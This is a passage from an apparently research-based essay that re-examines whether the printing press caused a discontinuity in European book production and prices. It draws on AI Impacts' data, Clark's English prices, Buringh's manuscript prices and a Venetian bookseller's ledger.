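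He is less sure about the cause of the rise. Monastic reform in Austria and southern Germany can explain only part of it, because Italy and other regions saw the same increase. Cheaper paper helped, and more people were copying books for their own use. Needham's example is a Latin-German dictionary that survives in about 250 fifteenth-century manuscripts, many of them signed by students.

This boom suggests a different baseline. Between 1426–30 and 1446–50, the number of dated manuscripts doubled about every 21 or 22 years. If all book production had been growing at that rate, the discontinuity is only about 20 years, which is moderate by AI Impacts' cut-offs and a ninth of the original result. Output rose fivefold, or 2.3 doublings, from 66,000 manuscripts a year in the late 1440s to an average of roughly 330,000 books a year, printed and handwritten, between 1454 and 1500. That rise took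 about thirty years, compared with about fifty on the earlier trend.

The new baseline has the advantage of resting on five regular observations from the 25 years just before the press, whereas the long baseline has one figure per century. Five points are also enough to count as a new trend under AI Impacts' rules.

But a 20-year discontinuity is probably too small, just as the result from century totals is probably too big. The rise may be partly a change in habits, if scribes in 1450 were more likely to date their manuscripts than scribes in 1430. Growth was also slowing before printers could have had much effect on it. If the early rate had continued, scribes would have left about 1,300 dated manuscripts from 1466–70, but they left 1,035, only three percent more than from the five years before. Each doubling of hand-copied books also needed twice as many hours of writing, so scribes could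 hardly have kept up that growth until 1500.

The dated manuscripts also suggest that book production jumped within a few years. In the late 1460s scribes and printers together produced perhaps 110,000 books a year, nearly all of them by hand. By 1472 and 1473 the total was about 177,000 a year, more than half of them printed. At the medieval growth rate, this 60 percent rise would have taken about 70 years, but it took about five. The result is a moderate discontinuity of around 65 years, dated to about 1470. This estimate depends on the guess of 250 copies per edition, but the jump doesn't come from having data points a century apart.

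### After 1500

AI Impacts describes every point in its series as the number of books produced in the previous hundred years, but its figure for 1550, 79 million, covers only fifty. Our World in Data's *Production of printed books per half century* (2026) shows that Buringh and Van Zanden's printed totals come in fifty-year blocks, and 79 million is the total for 1501 to 1550. The sixteenth-century total of 217 million confirms this, since subtracting 79 million leaves 138 million for the second half.

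The researchers compared fifty years of printing with a hundred years of earlier production, which understates the growth. A full count for 1451 to 1550 also includes the 12.6 million books printed before 1501 and whichever of the fifteenth century's five million manuscripts scribes copied after 1450, for a total of 92 to 97 million books. This raises the discontinuity for 1550 from 138 years to about 160.

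Comparing whole centuries avoids the problem. Sixteenth-century output was 12.4 times that of the fifteenth century. Measured against a baseline that runs up to the fifteenth century, this is a discontinuity of about 216 years, compared with 180 years for 1500, so the largest discontinuity in this series comes in the century after the invention. Our World in Data quotes the historians as saying that Western Europe produced about three million books in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts of the fourteenth century. Based on the half-century figures, three million seems closer to the annual average for 1551 to 1600. But even at the average for the preceding fifty years, 1.6 million a year, Western Europe would have matched the fourteenth century's total in under two years.

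AI Impacts also calculated that the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years before the press to 43 years after it. It suggests that falling prices and a growing market replaced monasteries, universities and towns as the sources of growth. The first and last totals in the table alone, 17.6 million books in the fifteenth century and 984 million in the eighteenth, give a slightly longer doubling time of 52 years.

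Output doubled every 28 years in the sixteenth century, every 77 in the seventeenth and every 113 in the eighteenth, when it was growing no faster than in the Middle Ages. Output was 3.3 times the level projected from the medieval trend in the fifteenth century, 21 times in the sixteenth, 26 times in the seventeenth and 25 times in the eighteenth. This looks like a single rise to a much higher level, mostly complete by 1600, rather than a lasting change in growth rate.

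The assumed print runs could explain part of the slowdown. Buringh and Van Zanden put the average run in 1800 at 1,000 copies and called this "quite a conservative estimate", since some Bibles, prayer books and school primers had by then reached more than 100,000. If the true total for the eighteenth century was twice as high, output was still doubling every 53 years.

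## The price of books in England, and the earlier fall that came with paper

AI Impacts took its record of English book prices from *Lifestyles of the Rich and Famous* (Clark, 2004), a study of living costs from 1209 to 1869. English labourers' wages bought little more in 1800 than in 1280, which seems to mean that technology had barely improved. Clark suspected that the picture would look different for people with tastes like those of modern Europeans, so he tracked the prices of goods that mainly the well-off could buy at the time, including books.

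England suits the study of prices because its medieval accounts survive unusually well. Churches, monasteries, colleges, charities and the government all recorded what they paid, and private purchases appear in the documents from 1208–09.

### From price quotes to a real price

Clark's table gives an index of the money price of books. To adjust for changes in the general price level, the economist Timothy Irwin, and later AI Impacts, divided each figure by Clark's cost of living index for the same date and multiplied by 100. For example, if the book index was 900 in some earlier year and the cost of living index was 50, the real price was 900 ÷ 50 × 100 = 1,800. The real price in 1860 is 100, so a book in that earlier year was 18 times as expensive in real terms as in 1860.

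The cost of living here is that of a fairly prosperous household buying the same goods every year. Clark found that the goods of the well-off became cheaper relative to labourers' wages between 1300 and 1730, so any fall in the price of books looks smaller against a prosperous household's expenses than against a worker's pay.

The early prices are a much bigger problem. Clark found only 32 quotes from before 1450, about one every seven or eight years. The manuscripts varied greatly in size and finish, which he says is hard to correct for. If one decade's quote came from a large service book for a church and the next decade's from a student's plain copy, the price of books would seem to collapse. The scale on Clark's chart runs up to 4,000 percent, and many of the decade averages before 1450 are still off the top. If that scale has the same base as AI Impacts' index, books in those decades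 cost more than forty times as much as in 1860. AI Impacts advises against making much of any single early point, or of the apparent rise in prices between 1360 and 1500.

### Clark's measure of productivity

A second measure covers the period after 1450. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark 2006) divides the wage of building craftsmen by the price of a book of standard characteristics. When this ratio rises, Clark infers that bookmaking has become more productive, because he regards labour as the main ultimate cost of a book.

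By this measure, productivity grew by 2.6 percent a year from the 1450s to the 1550s and by 0.8 percent a year over the next century. It did not grow from the 1650s to the 1850s. At these rates, productivity rose 13-fold in the first century and 2.2-fold in the second, or about 29-fold in all. A book that cost a craftsman 100 days' wages in the 1450s would have cost him about eight days' wages in the 1550s and between three and four in the 1650s.

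The usually quoted figure is 20-fold, from Our World in Data's account of Clark's book. The starting date may explain much of the gap, because Our World in Data's chart begins in the 1470s, and leaving out twenty years of growth at 2.6 percent lowers the total to about 17-fold.

Clark compares the first century of growth to cotton textiles in the Industrial Revolution, where productivity rose by 2.4 percent a year. Books had much less effect on the economy than cotton did because people spent little on them. England produced about 20,000 volumes a year in the first decade of the sixteenth century, worth 0.02 percent of national income, and 100,000 a year in the 1550s, worth 0.11 percent.

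These last figures are hard to reconcile with Clark's explanation that the share stayed small because books were getting cheaper. The number of volumes rose fivefold and their share of national income rose by about as much, so the average volume took up roughly the same fraction of national income in both periods. If its price had been falling by 2.6 percent a year against wages, that fraction should have shrunk by about 70 percent. Perhaps volumes were getting longer, or the estimates are too rough to compare. Most of the fall in price may also have happened by 1500, which would make it much more abrupt than the average for the century suggests.

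### The drop around 1350

AI Impacts' graph of real book prices has two major drops, one around 1350 and one after the invention of the press. Irwin (2013) attributes both to technology. In *Shining a Light on the Mysteries of State*, which examines why European governments began to disclose their finances, he writes that knowledge of paper-making spread from around 1150 and printing from around 1450. Both dramatically reduced the price of books, he argues, which made it easier to store and pass on information.

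AI Impacts finds it plausible that paper caused the earlier drop but is not confident, because there are so few early prices and it had no precise dates for the spread of paper-making in England. Even good dates might not show whether paper was the cause, since English buyers could have imported paper long before anyone in England made it.

The Black Death is a rival explanation, and its date fits better. Buringh (2014) found in *Books do not die* that the plague of 1348–51 reduced the price of used books to between a half and two-thirds of what it had been. Buringh, one of the two historians who estimated book production, explains the mechanism in a 2020 post of the same title on the Economic and Social History Blog. A parchment book could last 400 years, but a medieval owner could expect to use it for only about 25, so most of the books people bought were second-hand. The plague killed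 about a third of Europe's population, but the books survived.

New books, meanwhile, became more expensive to make because wages rose. According to Clark, the daily wage of English craftsmen averaged 2.5 pence in the first half of the fourteenth century and 4 pence in the second, a rise of 60 percent. The price of nails, also made by hand, rose from 2.9 to 5.3 pence a pound. Judging by labour costs alone, a newly copied manuscript should have become more expensive after 1350.

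Cheap paper should have lowered the price of new books and kept it down, whereas the plague should have made used books cheaper only until demand recovered. Buringh sees a recovery after some decades, which he attributes to more schooling and higher literacy. The apparent rise in English prices after 1360 would fit that, but it rests on the same few quotes. Clark's record doesn't contain enough prices to separate new books from used ones, and paper and plague may both have contributed to the drop.

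### A larger sample of manuscript prices

By 2020 Buringh had collected nearly 1,600 prices from wills, inventories and contracts dating from about 1250 to 1500, about fifty times as many as in Clark's early sample. To compare books of different lengths, he counted or estimated the characters in almost 600 medieval texts and expressed each price as grams of silver per thousand characters. He treats liturgical books separately because scribes wrote them in larger letters on better parchment, and he also separates books made to order from used ones.

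In this sample, the price of text was falling long before the press. Buringh thinks faster writing played an important part, because scribes used smaller letters and more abbreviations. After the plague and the recovery, prices fell again from 1425. He says that printing cannot have caused this fall, since he thinks it began to influence prices only after 1470, and that he has yet to work out the cause.

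The dated manuscripts discussed in the previous section indicate that scribes were producing more books in the 1430s and 1440s, just as prices were falling. A loss of interest among readers would have lowered both output and prices, so it is more likely that books had become cheaper to make, and cheaper paper is an obvious possible reason.

If English prices also fell from 1425, some of the 13-fold gain that Clark measures from the 1450s may have little to do with the press. William Caxton did not set up the first press in England until 1476, although English readers could buy printed books from abroad before then.

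### Why cheap paper made printing worthwhile

The essay *Two Kinds of Technology Change* uses the press as an example of inventions that become worthwhile only after prices change. When parchment cost far more than the writing on it, beautiful handwriting added relatively little to the price of a book, and there was not much to gain by replacing scribes.

Paper changed this, though it was slow to reach Europe. According to Shatzmiller, it began to replace papyrus and parchment in the Middle East in the eighth century and was easier to produce. European production did not get properly under way until the 1300s. Making paper takes a lot of pounding. According to *How the invention of paper changed the world*, mills at Fabriano, in Italy, used mountain streams to drive heavy hammers that reduced cotton to pulp.

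The earlier example of a parchment section, at three florins for the skins and one for the writing, also shows the combined effect of paper and printing. Using paper at a fifth of a florin instead of parchment reduces the cost to 1.2 florins, a 3.3-fold fall, and copying then makes up five-sixths of the cost. If a printer reduces the cost of copying to a twentieth of a florin, the section costs a quarter of a florin, a further 4.8-fold fall.

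In this example, the press would have saved only about a quarter of the cost of a book on parchment, so it is worth little before paper and a great deal after it. The example also produces two falls of roughly similar size about a century apart, as in the English prices.

Print could save material as well as labour. Clark notes that handwriting was imprecise and had to be large, so a manuscript used about twice as much page area per word as a modern book. That raised the cost of binding and of parchment or paper.

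Some readers of the essay objected that price was not the real obstacle. One thought the missing piece was Gutenberg's cheap cast type, without which printing is no cheaper than copying by hand. Another pointed out that a century passed between the growth of paper-making and the press, which is a long time if all the necessary ideas were available. The same reader added that the price of paper fell only because knowledge of how to make it had spread from China through the Muslim world to Spain, so the high price was also due to a lack of knowledge.

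These objections weaken the essay's claim that "The limiting factor wasn't insight, it was prices", but most of its economic argument still holds. The cost of parchment can explain why a European in 1250 had little reason to develop a press, but not why nobody had one in 1400, which the difficulty of casting type can explain.

Rising wages may have been a further incentive. Prospect's *The bright side of the black death* reports that the historian James Belich calls printing with movable metal type "a creature of plague". When labour became scarce, anyone who could do without scribes stood to save more. But the reviewer cautions that Belich sometimes links developments decades or even centuries apart, and the press came a hundred years after the plague.

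### Where the baseline starts

Whether the press was a discontinuity in English book prices depends on which earlier years set the expected trend. Prices between the drop around 1350 and the press cluster within a range, but they are too sparse and noisy to give a rate of change. AI Impacts thinks the press was a discontinuity from those years for a wide variety of plausible rates. If the trend also includes the years before paper, the researchers see no clear discontinuity, because the price of printed books could be part of a fall that paper had started. They conclude that the data are too poor to settle the question.

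Clark's productivity figures show roughly how steep the earlier fall would have to be. The 13-fold gain between the 1450s and the 1550s equals 3.7 halvings of the price relative to wages. The table gives the size of the discontinuity for several earlier trends, calculated with the method for exponential trends, minus the 100 years that passed.

| Time for the price to halve before 1450 | Total fall this implies, 1250–1450 | Discontinuity, 1450s–1550s |
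|---|---|---|
| No fall | None | Infinite |
| 200 years | 2-fold | 640 years |
| 100 years | 4-fold | 270 years |
| 50 years | 16-fold | 85 years |
| 27 years | 170-fold | None |

The discontinuity is large (at least 100 years) unless the price had been halving every 54 years or faster before the press. At that rate, the price would have fallen 13-fold in the two centuries before the press, as much as it fell in the century after. Buringh's findings don't suggest so steep a decline. The plague, the most dramatic event he describes, at most halved prices, and they later recovered.

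AI Impacts' doubt is still reasonable, because a researcher could start the baseline just before the drop. A 17-fold fall over the 110 years from 1340 to 1450 would match the speed of the fall after the press and leave no discontinuity. The data could show a fall that large even if prices had really fallen less, because AI Impacts calculates a trend from the first and last points of the baseline. One lavish manuscript in the 1340s and one plain one in the 1440s could be enough.

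Whether the baseline should include the drop around 1350 depends on its cause. If the plague caused it by reducing the number of buyers, a baseline meant to capture progress in making books should leave it out. If the cause was paper, a real advance in bookmaking, there is a better case for including it. Even then, the drop shows only that book prices could fall sharply before the press, and is weak evidence for a steady rate of decline that printing merely continued.

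A large number in the table doesn't mean that prices fell suddenly. Growth of 2.6 percent a year comes to 29 percent in a decade. If prices had been halving every hundred years, that gain would equal 37 years of progress at the earlier rate, or 27 years more than the decade it took, which is a moderate discontinuity. Taken at face value, Clark's averages show a change in growth rate that faded after a century and had ended by the 1650s.

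The data in *Book prices and sizes in Europe, 1275-1450* (Buringh 2018) could supply a better baseline. They cover the prices and page counts of manuscripts from eight European regions, grouped into six periods. Joining them to Clark's figures would first require a common unit, because Buringh measures prices in silver and Clark in wages, and how much labour a gram of silver could buy changed a great deal after the plague. Periods of about thirty years are too long to show a sudden fall, but they would be enough to distinguish a halving every 200 years from a halving every 50.

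### Sempere's objection to "robust"

Sempere thinks AI Impacts' test for a robust discontinuity is too strict because it excludes jumps that probably happened but left ambiguous records or none. His example is the fall in book prices after the printing press.

The test excludes most candidates. Grace counts 15 events that caused a robust discontinuity of at least ten years, ten of them large. Another 48 events departed from the expected trend by at least ten years, but she set them aside because the earlier trend was too unclear for the departure to seem remarkable. She does not claim that those 48 were ordinary progress, but a reader who uses only the robust cases to estimate how often jumps occurred will miss more of them in periods with poor records. A collapse in English book prices in the 1450s, however sudden, could hardly have passed the test, because only 32 quotes cover the previous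 two and a half centuries.

Without the test, the same 32 price quotes would probably show several jumps, some only because a cheap book happened to follow an expensive one. Sempere relied on his own judgement of each technology, and he admits that his interest in discontinuities may lead him to see too many.

The fall in English book prices was probably large, since the earlier trend would have to be implausibly steep for the fall to be small by comparison. The evidence that it was sudden is much weaker. Clark's averages spread the fall over a century, and only the odd figures for English book spending weakly suggest that most of it came before 1500.

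## Book prices on the Continent after 1450

The Continental evidence on book prices is richer than the English record and gives a better idea of how quickly prices fell. It includes actual sales, recorded daily in a Venetian shop's ledger. The best-known figures, however, are Dutch estimates, which need more careful interpretation than they usually get.

### A Dutch series built from costs

AI Impacts looked only briefly at a series of real book prices in the Netherlands from 1460 to 1800, because the series starts after the press and so has no earlier trend to compare with. It also dates the fall in prices in two ways. In the main text, it puts the fall at about fivefold between 1460 and 1550, or 1.8 percent a year. In a footnote, it uses values read off a chart at Our World in Data and puts the index at 100 to 120 in the 1460s and 1470s and at about 20 by 1485. A fivefold fall between 1475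 and 1485 would be 15 percent a year.

Jan Luiten van Zanden, one of the two historians who estimated European book production, compiled the series. Our World in Data took its chart from his 2009 book, but he had published an earlier version in Dutch. That article, *De timmerman, de boekdrukker en het ontstaan van de Europese kenniseconomie* (van Zanden 2005), put the fall at 50 to 60 percent between 1475 and 1495. An index of 100 in 1475 would then have fallen to between 40 and 50 by 1495, which doesn't fit a figure of 20 in 1485. Unless he revised the series heavily before 2009, the longer period in AI Impacts' main text is the better reading.

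Van Zanden's series uses the simulated cost of producing a book as a guide to its price. He based the simulation on Dutch wages and paper prices, with allowances for larger print runs and printers' growing experience. Records of what people actually paid are scarce. Bibliopolis notes that historians depend mainly on what buyers wrote in their copies and on scattered archives, and that these sums are hard to relate to the cost of living. The reliable prices that van Zanden did have fell faster than his simulation, by up to about 70 percent.

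In a simulation like this, prices tend to fall steeply at first and then level off. If setting up an edition costs 500 units, and the paper and presswork for each copy cost one unit, then each copy costs six units in a run of 100, two in a run of 500 and one and a half in a run of 1,000. If van Zanden assumed that print runs grew mostly before 1500, as he did in his estimates of book production, much of the price fall in his model would also come before 1500. Cheaper paper also contributed. Paper often made up about half the cost of a book, and van Zanden thinks its price fell quickly because papermakers improved their methods and expanded to meet the printers' demand.

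The simulation leaves out the initial switch from handwriting to print. Van Zanden cites an estimate that in 1470 a printed text cost 50 to 80 percent less than its handwritten equivalent. Given the later fall of 50 to 60 percent, a buyer in 1495 paid between a twelfth and a quarter of what a manuscript had cost in 1470.

### A century of falling prices

The economists Dittmar and Seabold have assembled a broader set of prices. *New media and competition* (2019) studies what printers published in European cities between 1454 and 1600, and how competition affected it. Dittmar and Seabold summarised their price evidence in an article for the LSE Business Review, a blog of the London School of Economics. The article charts archival prices of manuscripts and printed books from before and after the arrival of printing. It doesn't give the number of prices or where they come from, so it is hard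 to judge how well the averages represent Europe as a whole.

Dittmar and Seabold found that the raw price of books fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century after Gutenberg. At that rate, prices halve about every 28 years and fall elevenfold in a century. Dittmar and Seabold think printing started a sustained decline, and they stress that it was not a one-time drop.

After adjustment for differences in content and physical features, such as format, illustration and the use of several ink colours, book prices fell by 1.7 percent a year. At that rate, they halved every 40 years and fell about five-and-a-half-fold in a century. The remaining factor of two in the unadjusted elevenfold fall, a little under a third of the yearly rate, came from changes in the books themselves.

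The usual way to make such an adjustment is to fit an equation to all the prices at once:

log(price) = a + b × year + c × pages + d × illustrated + … + error

Each feature has a coefficient that measures how much it adds to the price of a book in a given year. The coefficient *b* is then the yearly percentage change in price for a book whose features stay the same. Suppose the average book had 400 pages and cost 110 coins in 1460, and had 200 pages and cost 10 coins in 1560. The raw price fell by a factor of 11. If price rises in proportion to length, the price per page fell from 0.275 to 0.05 coins, a factor of 5.5.

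An equation can only correct for features that someone has recorded. The Antwerp printer Christopher Plantin issued 1,213 copies of his great Bible of 1568–72 on four kinds of paper. Bibliopolis gives their prices as 70 to 100 guilders, so the most expensive copies cost over 40 percent more than the cheapest for the same text. Paper also varied in ordinary books. *The economic revolution in book design that went unnoticed* (Proot 2023) traces changes in paper thickness in books from the Southern Netherlands between 1473 and about 1550. If printers moved to thinner paper, an index that ignores thickness will count some of the loss in quality as a fall in price.

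Price series also err in the other direction, because none of them accounts for the accuracy of the text. Van Zanden points out that proofreading let a printer make a whole edition of identical and more or less correct copies, whereas scribes introduced their own mistakes. A buyer of a printed Cicero in 1500 may have got a better text than the buyer of a manuscript.

### One more printer in town

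Dittmar and Seabold also found that book prices in a city fell by 25 percent when another printing firm entered the market, and by even more when the city went from one firm to several. Many cities had only one printer at first, and Dittmar and Seabold say that moving books between cities was extremely costly. Guilds did not regulate printing, so little else prevented a rival from opening a press if he could raise the money.

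A lack of competition may explain why prices fell later than costs. A lone printer had little reason to charge much less than a scribe, however cheaply he could produce a copy, and buyers benefited only when a rival appeared. According to van Zanden, about 100 towns had at least one press in 1480 and 236 had one in 1500, so competition was probably spreading in the decades when prices fell most.

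If book prices had been halving every hundred years before the press, a drop of 25 percent would equal about 40 years of progress at that rate. For readers in one city, that would be a moderate discontinuity if it happened within a few years. But printers entered different cities in different years, so an average across Europe would show a smooth decline even if prices dropped suddenly in each city.

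The cause is somewhat uncertain because printers chose where to settle. A new paper mill or university might have attracted a second printer and also changed book prices directly. Dittmar and Seabold addressed this by studying cities where a printer had died, which altered competition for reasons unrelated to the market. Their abstract reports that test for what printers published and for how cities later developed, but does not mention prices.

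The effect of local competition on book prices also depends on how far books travelled. Ammannati (2018), in *Book prices and monetary issues in Renaissance Europe*, warns against comparing prices in separate markets as if each served only local demand. Books circulated within Europe, so distant competitors and transport costs also affected their prices.

### Different books as well as cheaper ones

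The economist Qiyi Charlotte Zhao goes further and questions whether lower prices were printing's main benefit to readers. Zhao's paper uses detailed data on individual books and printing firms. The Marginal Revolution blog post *Technological Change and the Market for Books, 1450-1550* (October 2025) reproduces a version of the abstract.

Zhao's main findings are that printers had an incentive to produce shorter, simpler books for poorer and less educated readers, and that they tended to publish different titles and trade them widely instead of competing directly in their own cities.

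The costs of an edition gave printers reasons to favour short, simple books and to avoid duplicating each other's titles. A scribe usually worked to order, so a long and difficult book was no riskier for him than a short one. A printer had to pay for type, labour and paper first and then find hundreds of buyers for the same text. A short book tied up less money, and a simple one had more potential readers. If two printers issued the same title, each had to pay for the typesetting and they had to share the customers, so it made sense for one of them to print something else and exchange stock.

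The two versions of the abstract differ in how far they reject the traditional view. In the version on Marginal Revolution, printing did not *simply* make medieval books cheaper and more abundant. In the version on Zhao's website, "simply" is gone, and printing's main contribution "might lie in fostering popular demand for literacy" through books that were unprofitable to produce as manuscripts. The first, weaker claim is easier to accept because long texts that medieval readers already wanted did become much cheaper, as the Venetian prices below show.

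Jeremiah Dittmar found independent evidence, summarised by Our World in Data, that the variety of topics in English books rose sharply after 1500. He sorted the books by topic with machine learning, then calculated an effective number of topics, which is one divided by the sum of the squares of each topic's share of all books. Ten equally common topics give ten, while a market with 80 percent religion and two other topics at 10 percent each gives only about 1.5. The data begin in the late 1400s, when printers were already at work, so they can't be used to compare printed books with manuscripts.

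Zhao's argument makes it harder to summarise the fall in book prices in one index. The adjusted rate of 1.7 percent estimates how much cheaper a given kind of book became. The raw rate of 2.4 percent is closer to the fall in the price of a typical purchase, which also reflects a shift to shorter or plainer books. Neither rate can include a reader who bought nothing in 1450 and a small prayer book in 1550, because that reader has no earlier price. Economists have the same problem when they measure price changes for any new product.

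### What a Venetian bookseller charged

The ledger of Francesco de Madiis, a bookseller near the Rialto in Venice, records his sales between May 1484 and January 1488. The historian Cristina Dondi, who is studying it with Neil Harris, describes it in *From the Corpus Iuris to ‘psalterioli da puti’, on Parchment, Bound, Gilt* (2020) as the largest surviving set of prices for goods sold over the counter in the fifteenth century. It covers about 25,000 books in some 6,950 sales. About 85 percent of the sales came to less than one ducat, which was worth 124 soldi, and around 1,160 came to ten soldi or less. An ordinary builder earned 15 soldi a day and a master builder 28.

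The table compares a few of the prices with the ordinary builder's wage. All the prices are for unbound copies on paper. The number of sheets is calculated from the number of leaves, since a sheet makes two leaves in folio and four in the smaller quarto format.

| Book | Sheets | Price in soldi | Builder's days of work | Soldi per sheet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guarino's Latin grammar | 9.5 | 4 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
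| *The Imitation of Christ* | 13 | 10, later 6 | 0.7, later 0.4 | 0.8, later 0.5 |
| Cicero's letters, with commentary | 133 | 60, later 40 | 4, later 2.7 | 0.5, later 0.3 |
| *Catholicon* (Latin encyclopedia) | 178 | 120 | 8 | 0.7 |
| Roman law with commentary, six volumes | 814 | 1,240 | 83 | 1.5 |

Apart from the law books, the price per sheet varies much less than the price of the whole book. A short book was cheap mainly because it used less paper and presswork, so an index that ignores length can be badly misleading. The table also includes two price falls within four years, of a third for Cicero and 40 percent for the *Imitation*. Sellers may have cut these prices to clear old stock, since the copies of each book were probably from the same edition.

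The prices also allow a rough comparison with copying by hand. De Madiis sold 246 Bibles at 60 soldi, or four days of a builder's pay. A scribe would have needed about 200 days to copy a complete Bible, which at a builder's wage comes to 3,000 soldi, fifty times as much. Guarino's grammar has 76 pages. At a guess of 250 words a page, a scribe would have needed six days to copy it, at a cost of about 95 soldi, or 24 times the shop price. Scribes may have earned more than builders, and their customers also had to pay for paper or parchment, but a reader could often find a used manuscript for less than the cost of a new one. Even so, buyers' savings were clearly far smaller than the often quoted 341-fold fall in the cost of copying.

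The shop's best-selling title was a small psalter for children, which began with the alphabet and went on to common prayers and psalms. De Madiis sold 659 copies for between one and four soldi each. Dondi thinks the presses of Venice must have produced thousands of copies, probably tens of thousands, yet only one copy from before the end of 1487 survives. This is a serious problem for any price series that relies on notes in surviving books, because the cheapest books were the most likely to disappear.

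The psalter supports Zhao's point about simple books for new readers, though its contents came from a medieval tradition and schoolbooks existed before printing. The ledger also gives some support to Zhao on trade. Dondi and Harris have provisionally identified 688 editions in it, of which 234 came from outside Venice. Nearly all of these were Italian, but 17 came from Cologne, Basel and Reutlingen. The true number may be higher, because Dondi and Harris initially assumed a Venetian edition when an entry could refer to several. Harris (2014), in *Exporting books from Milan to Venice in the 15th century*, identifies the Milanese editions by labels in the ledger, or because no other edition was available. Venice was the largest centre of printing in Europe, and if a third of the titles in a shop there were imports, transport costs can't have been prohibitive, at least within northern Italy.

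### The same text, twenty years apart

Dondi compares some of the ledger's prices with those earlier buyers recorded for the same works. In 1461 the monks of San Giorgio Maggiore in Venice bought the *Rationale*, a guide to the meaning of church services, for 18 ducats. De Madiis sold a later edition for 50 soldi. Dondi converts 18 ducats to 1,240 soldi and so describes a 25-fold fall, but at 124 soldi to the ducat, 18 ducats is 2,232 soldi and the fall is 45-fold.

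Most of that fall is due to the change from parchment to paper. All known copies of the 1459 edition are on parchment, except one that seems to consist of proof sheets, whereas de Madiis's 50-soldi copies were on paper. In his shop a parchment copy generally cost six times as much as a paper one, so dividing the early price by six roughly adjusts for the difference in material.

| Work | Early price | Price in the ledger | Raw fall | Fall after allowing for parchment |
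|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Rationale* | 18 ducats, 1461 | 50 soldi | 45-fold | 7-fold |
| *Catholicon* | 32 ducats, 1470 | 120 soldi | 33-fold | 5.5-fold |
| Cicero's letters | 4 florins, 1468 | 40 soldi | 10-fold | 10-fold |

Dondi does not describe the early Cicero as a parchment copy, so its price is left unadjusted. The later edition also offered buyers more, since it came with a commentary. The adjusted price falls are roughly 7 to 13 percent a year, several times the average that Dittmar and Seabold found.

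Dondi picked these three examples, from different cities, to illustrate falling prices, and the early prices may include decoration and binding. Binding alone generally doubled a book's price in the ledger. If all three early copies were bound, the falls would be half as large, or roughly 5 to 10 percent a year.

Another of Dondi's examples may not show a fall in price. A clergyman in Würzburg paid 18 florins for a local missal in 1481, including parchment, decoration and binding. A copy of the 1499 edition cost its owner five florins in 1501. At the Venetian ratio, a parchment copy at 18 florins corresponds to a paper copy at about three. If the second copy was on paper, the missal had become more expensive.

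### How steep the start was

None of these sources reports a drop in book prices around 1450. Dondi finds that printed books were as expensive as manuscripts in the 1460s, and that prices first dropped in the 1470s, fell very noticeably in the 1480s and fell substantially again in the 1490s. Van Zanden also places most of the fall after 1470. His figure of 50 to 80 percent for the advantage of print in 1470 is hard to reconcile with Dondi's account of the 1460s. Both could be true if prices were already falling at the end of that decade, or if the expensive copies were mostly on parchment.

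The sources differ more on how fast prices fell. For each rate, the table shows the discontinuity implied by the fall over the first twenty years, given two possible rates of decline before printing.

| Evidence | Fall in twenty years | If prices had halved every 100 years | If prices had halved every 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dittmar and Seabold, adjusted | 29% | 30 years | 5 years |
| Dittmar and Seabold, raw | 38% | 50 years | 15 years |
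| Van Zanden's simulation | 50–60% | 80–112 years | 30–46 years |
| Van Zanden's actual prices | up to 70% | up to 154 years | up to 67 years |
| A fivefold fall, as for the *Catholicon* | 80% | 212 years | 96 years |

Judging whether the discontinuity was large therefore depends on evidence from a handful of books and on the rate at which prices changed before printing, which these series don't cover. Buringh's manuscript prices are the most promising source for that rate, but he found prices falling from 1425, so comparing the press with those last decades before printing would make it look less exceptional.

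Dondi calls the fall "gradual", and Dittmar and Seabold call it steady, but they are describing different lengths of time. A fivefold fall over twenty years is gradual to a bookseller adjusting his prices every season, though much steeper than the century's average of 2.4 percent a year. Both figures could be correct. If prices fell fivefold in the first twenty years and elevenfold over the century, they fell by only about 1 percent a year in the remaining eighty, and the average for the whole century would not show that slowdown.

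Book prices most likely fell sharply from around 1470, as presses and competition spread, and then more slowly until well into the sixteenth century. The evidence for the slower decline is better than the evidence for how sharp the first fall was. Venice may be the best place to check. Nuovo and De Battisti, in *The price of books in early modern Venice (1586–1600)*, analysed a large set of prices from the city a century after de Madiis's ledger. Comparing the same works in the two sources, adjusted for the rise in other prices, would give an idea of how much of the fall had already happened when de Madiis closed his ledger.

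## Effects on cities, universities and ideas

Copying costs, output and prices describe the book trade. A reader who commented on Sempere's study of fifty technologies argued that such measures miss the point, because a researcher with enough archival work, hindsight and variables can find a graph on which almost any change looks continuous. Coronavirus cases rose along a smooth curve, but the pandemic hardly felt smooth to the people it hit. The reader also doubted that progress in large ships had looked continuous to the Aztecs, and thought it would be more useful to ask whether the effects were abrupt for other large groups, especially for how they made decisions.

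Sempere replied that he had not been looking for continuity. Radar improved through several versions during the Second World War, and he still counted it as a discontinuity because progress was so fast. He added that radar affected the decisions of outsiders, since German submarines became much less effective once it was in use. If he had wrongly treated some jumps as gradual, his count of big jumps would be too low.

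Sempere did not say whose decisions the press changed, or how fast. The answer depends on the group, because any technology looks sudden to people who haven't watched it develop. For printing, the best records concern city residents and university professors.

### From Mainz to 205 cities

In the 1450s only a few men in Mainz knew how to cast type. *Information Technology and Economic Change* (Dittmar 2011) combined three catalogues of early printing and found that 205 of 1,811 European cities had a press by 1500. Dittmar counted only places that had at least 5,000 inhabitants at some time before 1800, so monasteries with presses are mostly missing. This may be why van Zanden's total for 1500 is higher, at 236 towns.

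Printers set up presses in 11 percent of cities, but they preferred large ones. In 1500, cities with presses held 58 percent of the inhabitants of all cities with known populations. Still, forty of Europe's hundred largest cities had no press, and neither did major ports such as Bordeaux, Marseille and Dublin. The share of cities with a press was 16 percent in Germany, 14 percent in Italy and 2 percent in England.

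Among cities that had a press by 1500, the average arrival date was 1476. In *The Unacknowledged Revolution*, a review of Eisenstein's history of printing, Duffy (2000) describes 1460 to 1480 as the time when presses went from rare to common.

Secrecy slowed the spread of printing. Printers did not share the recipe for type metal, and the first known published instructions for casting type date from 1540. When one of his early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to take a press apart so that the heirs would not get it. Almost all the men who carried the technique across Europe were Germans who had trained with Gutenberg, his partners or their former apprentices. Cost was also an obstacle, since a printer who could not make his own type needed equipment worth four to ten years of a craftsman's wages.

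The press could arrive abruptly in a city, brought by a German printer using a technique that others had spent decades working out. At least one contemporary thought the whole world was changing. In a passage from 1474, quoted in VoxEU's *Information technology and economic change*, the Cologne monk Werner Rolewinck marvelled that books few students could once have consulted were now scattered among all nations. He was exaggerating, and as the author of a printed chronicle he had a stake in printing, but he was writing only about twenty years after the Gutenberg Bible.

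### Did cities with presses grow faster?

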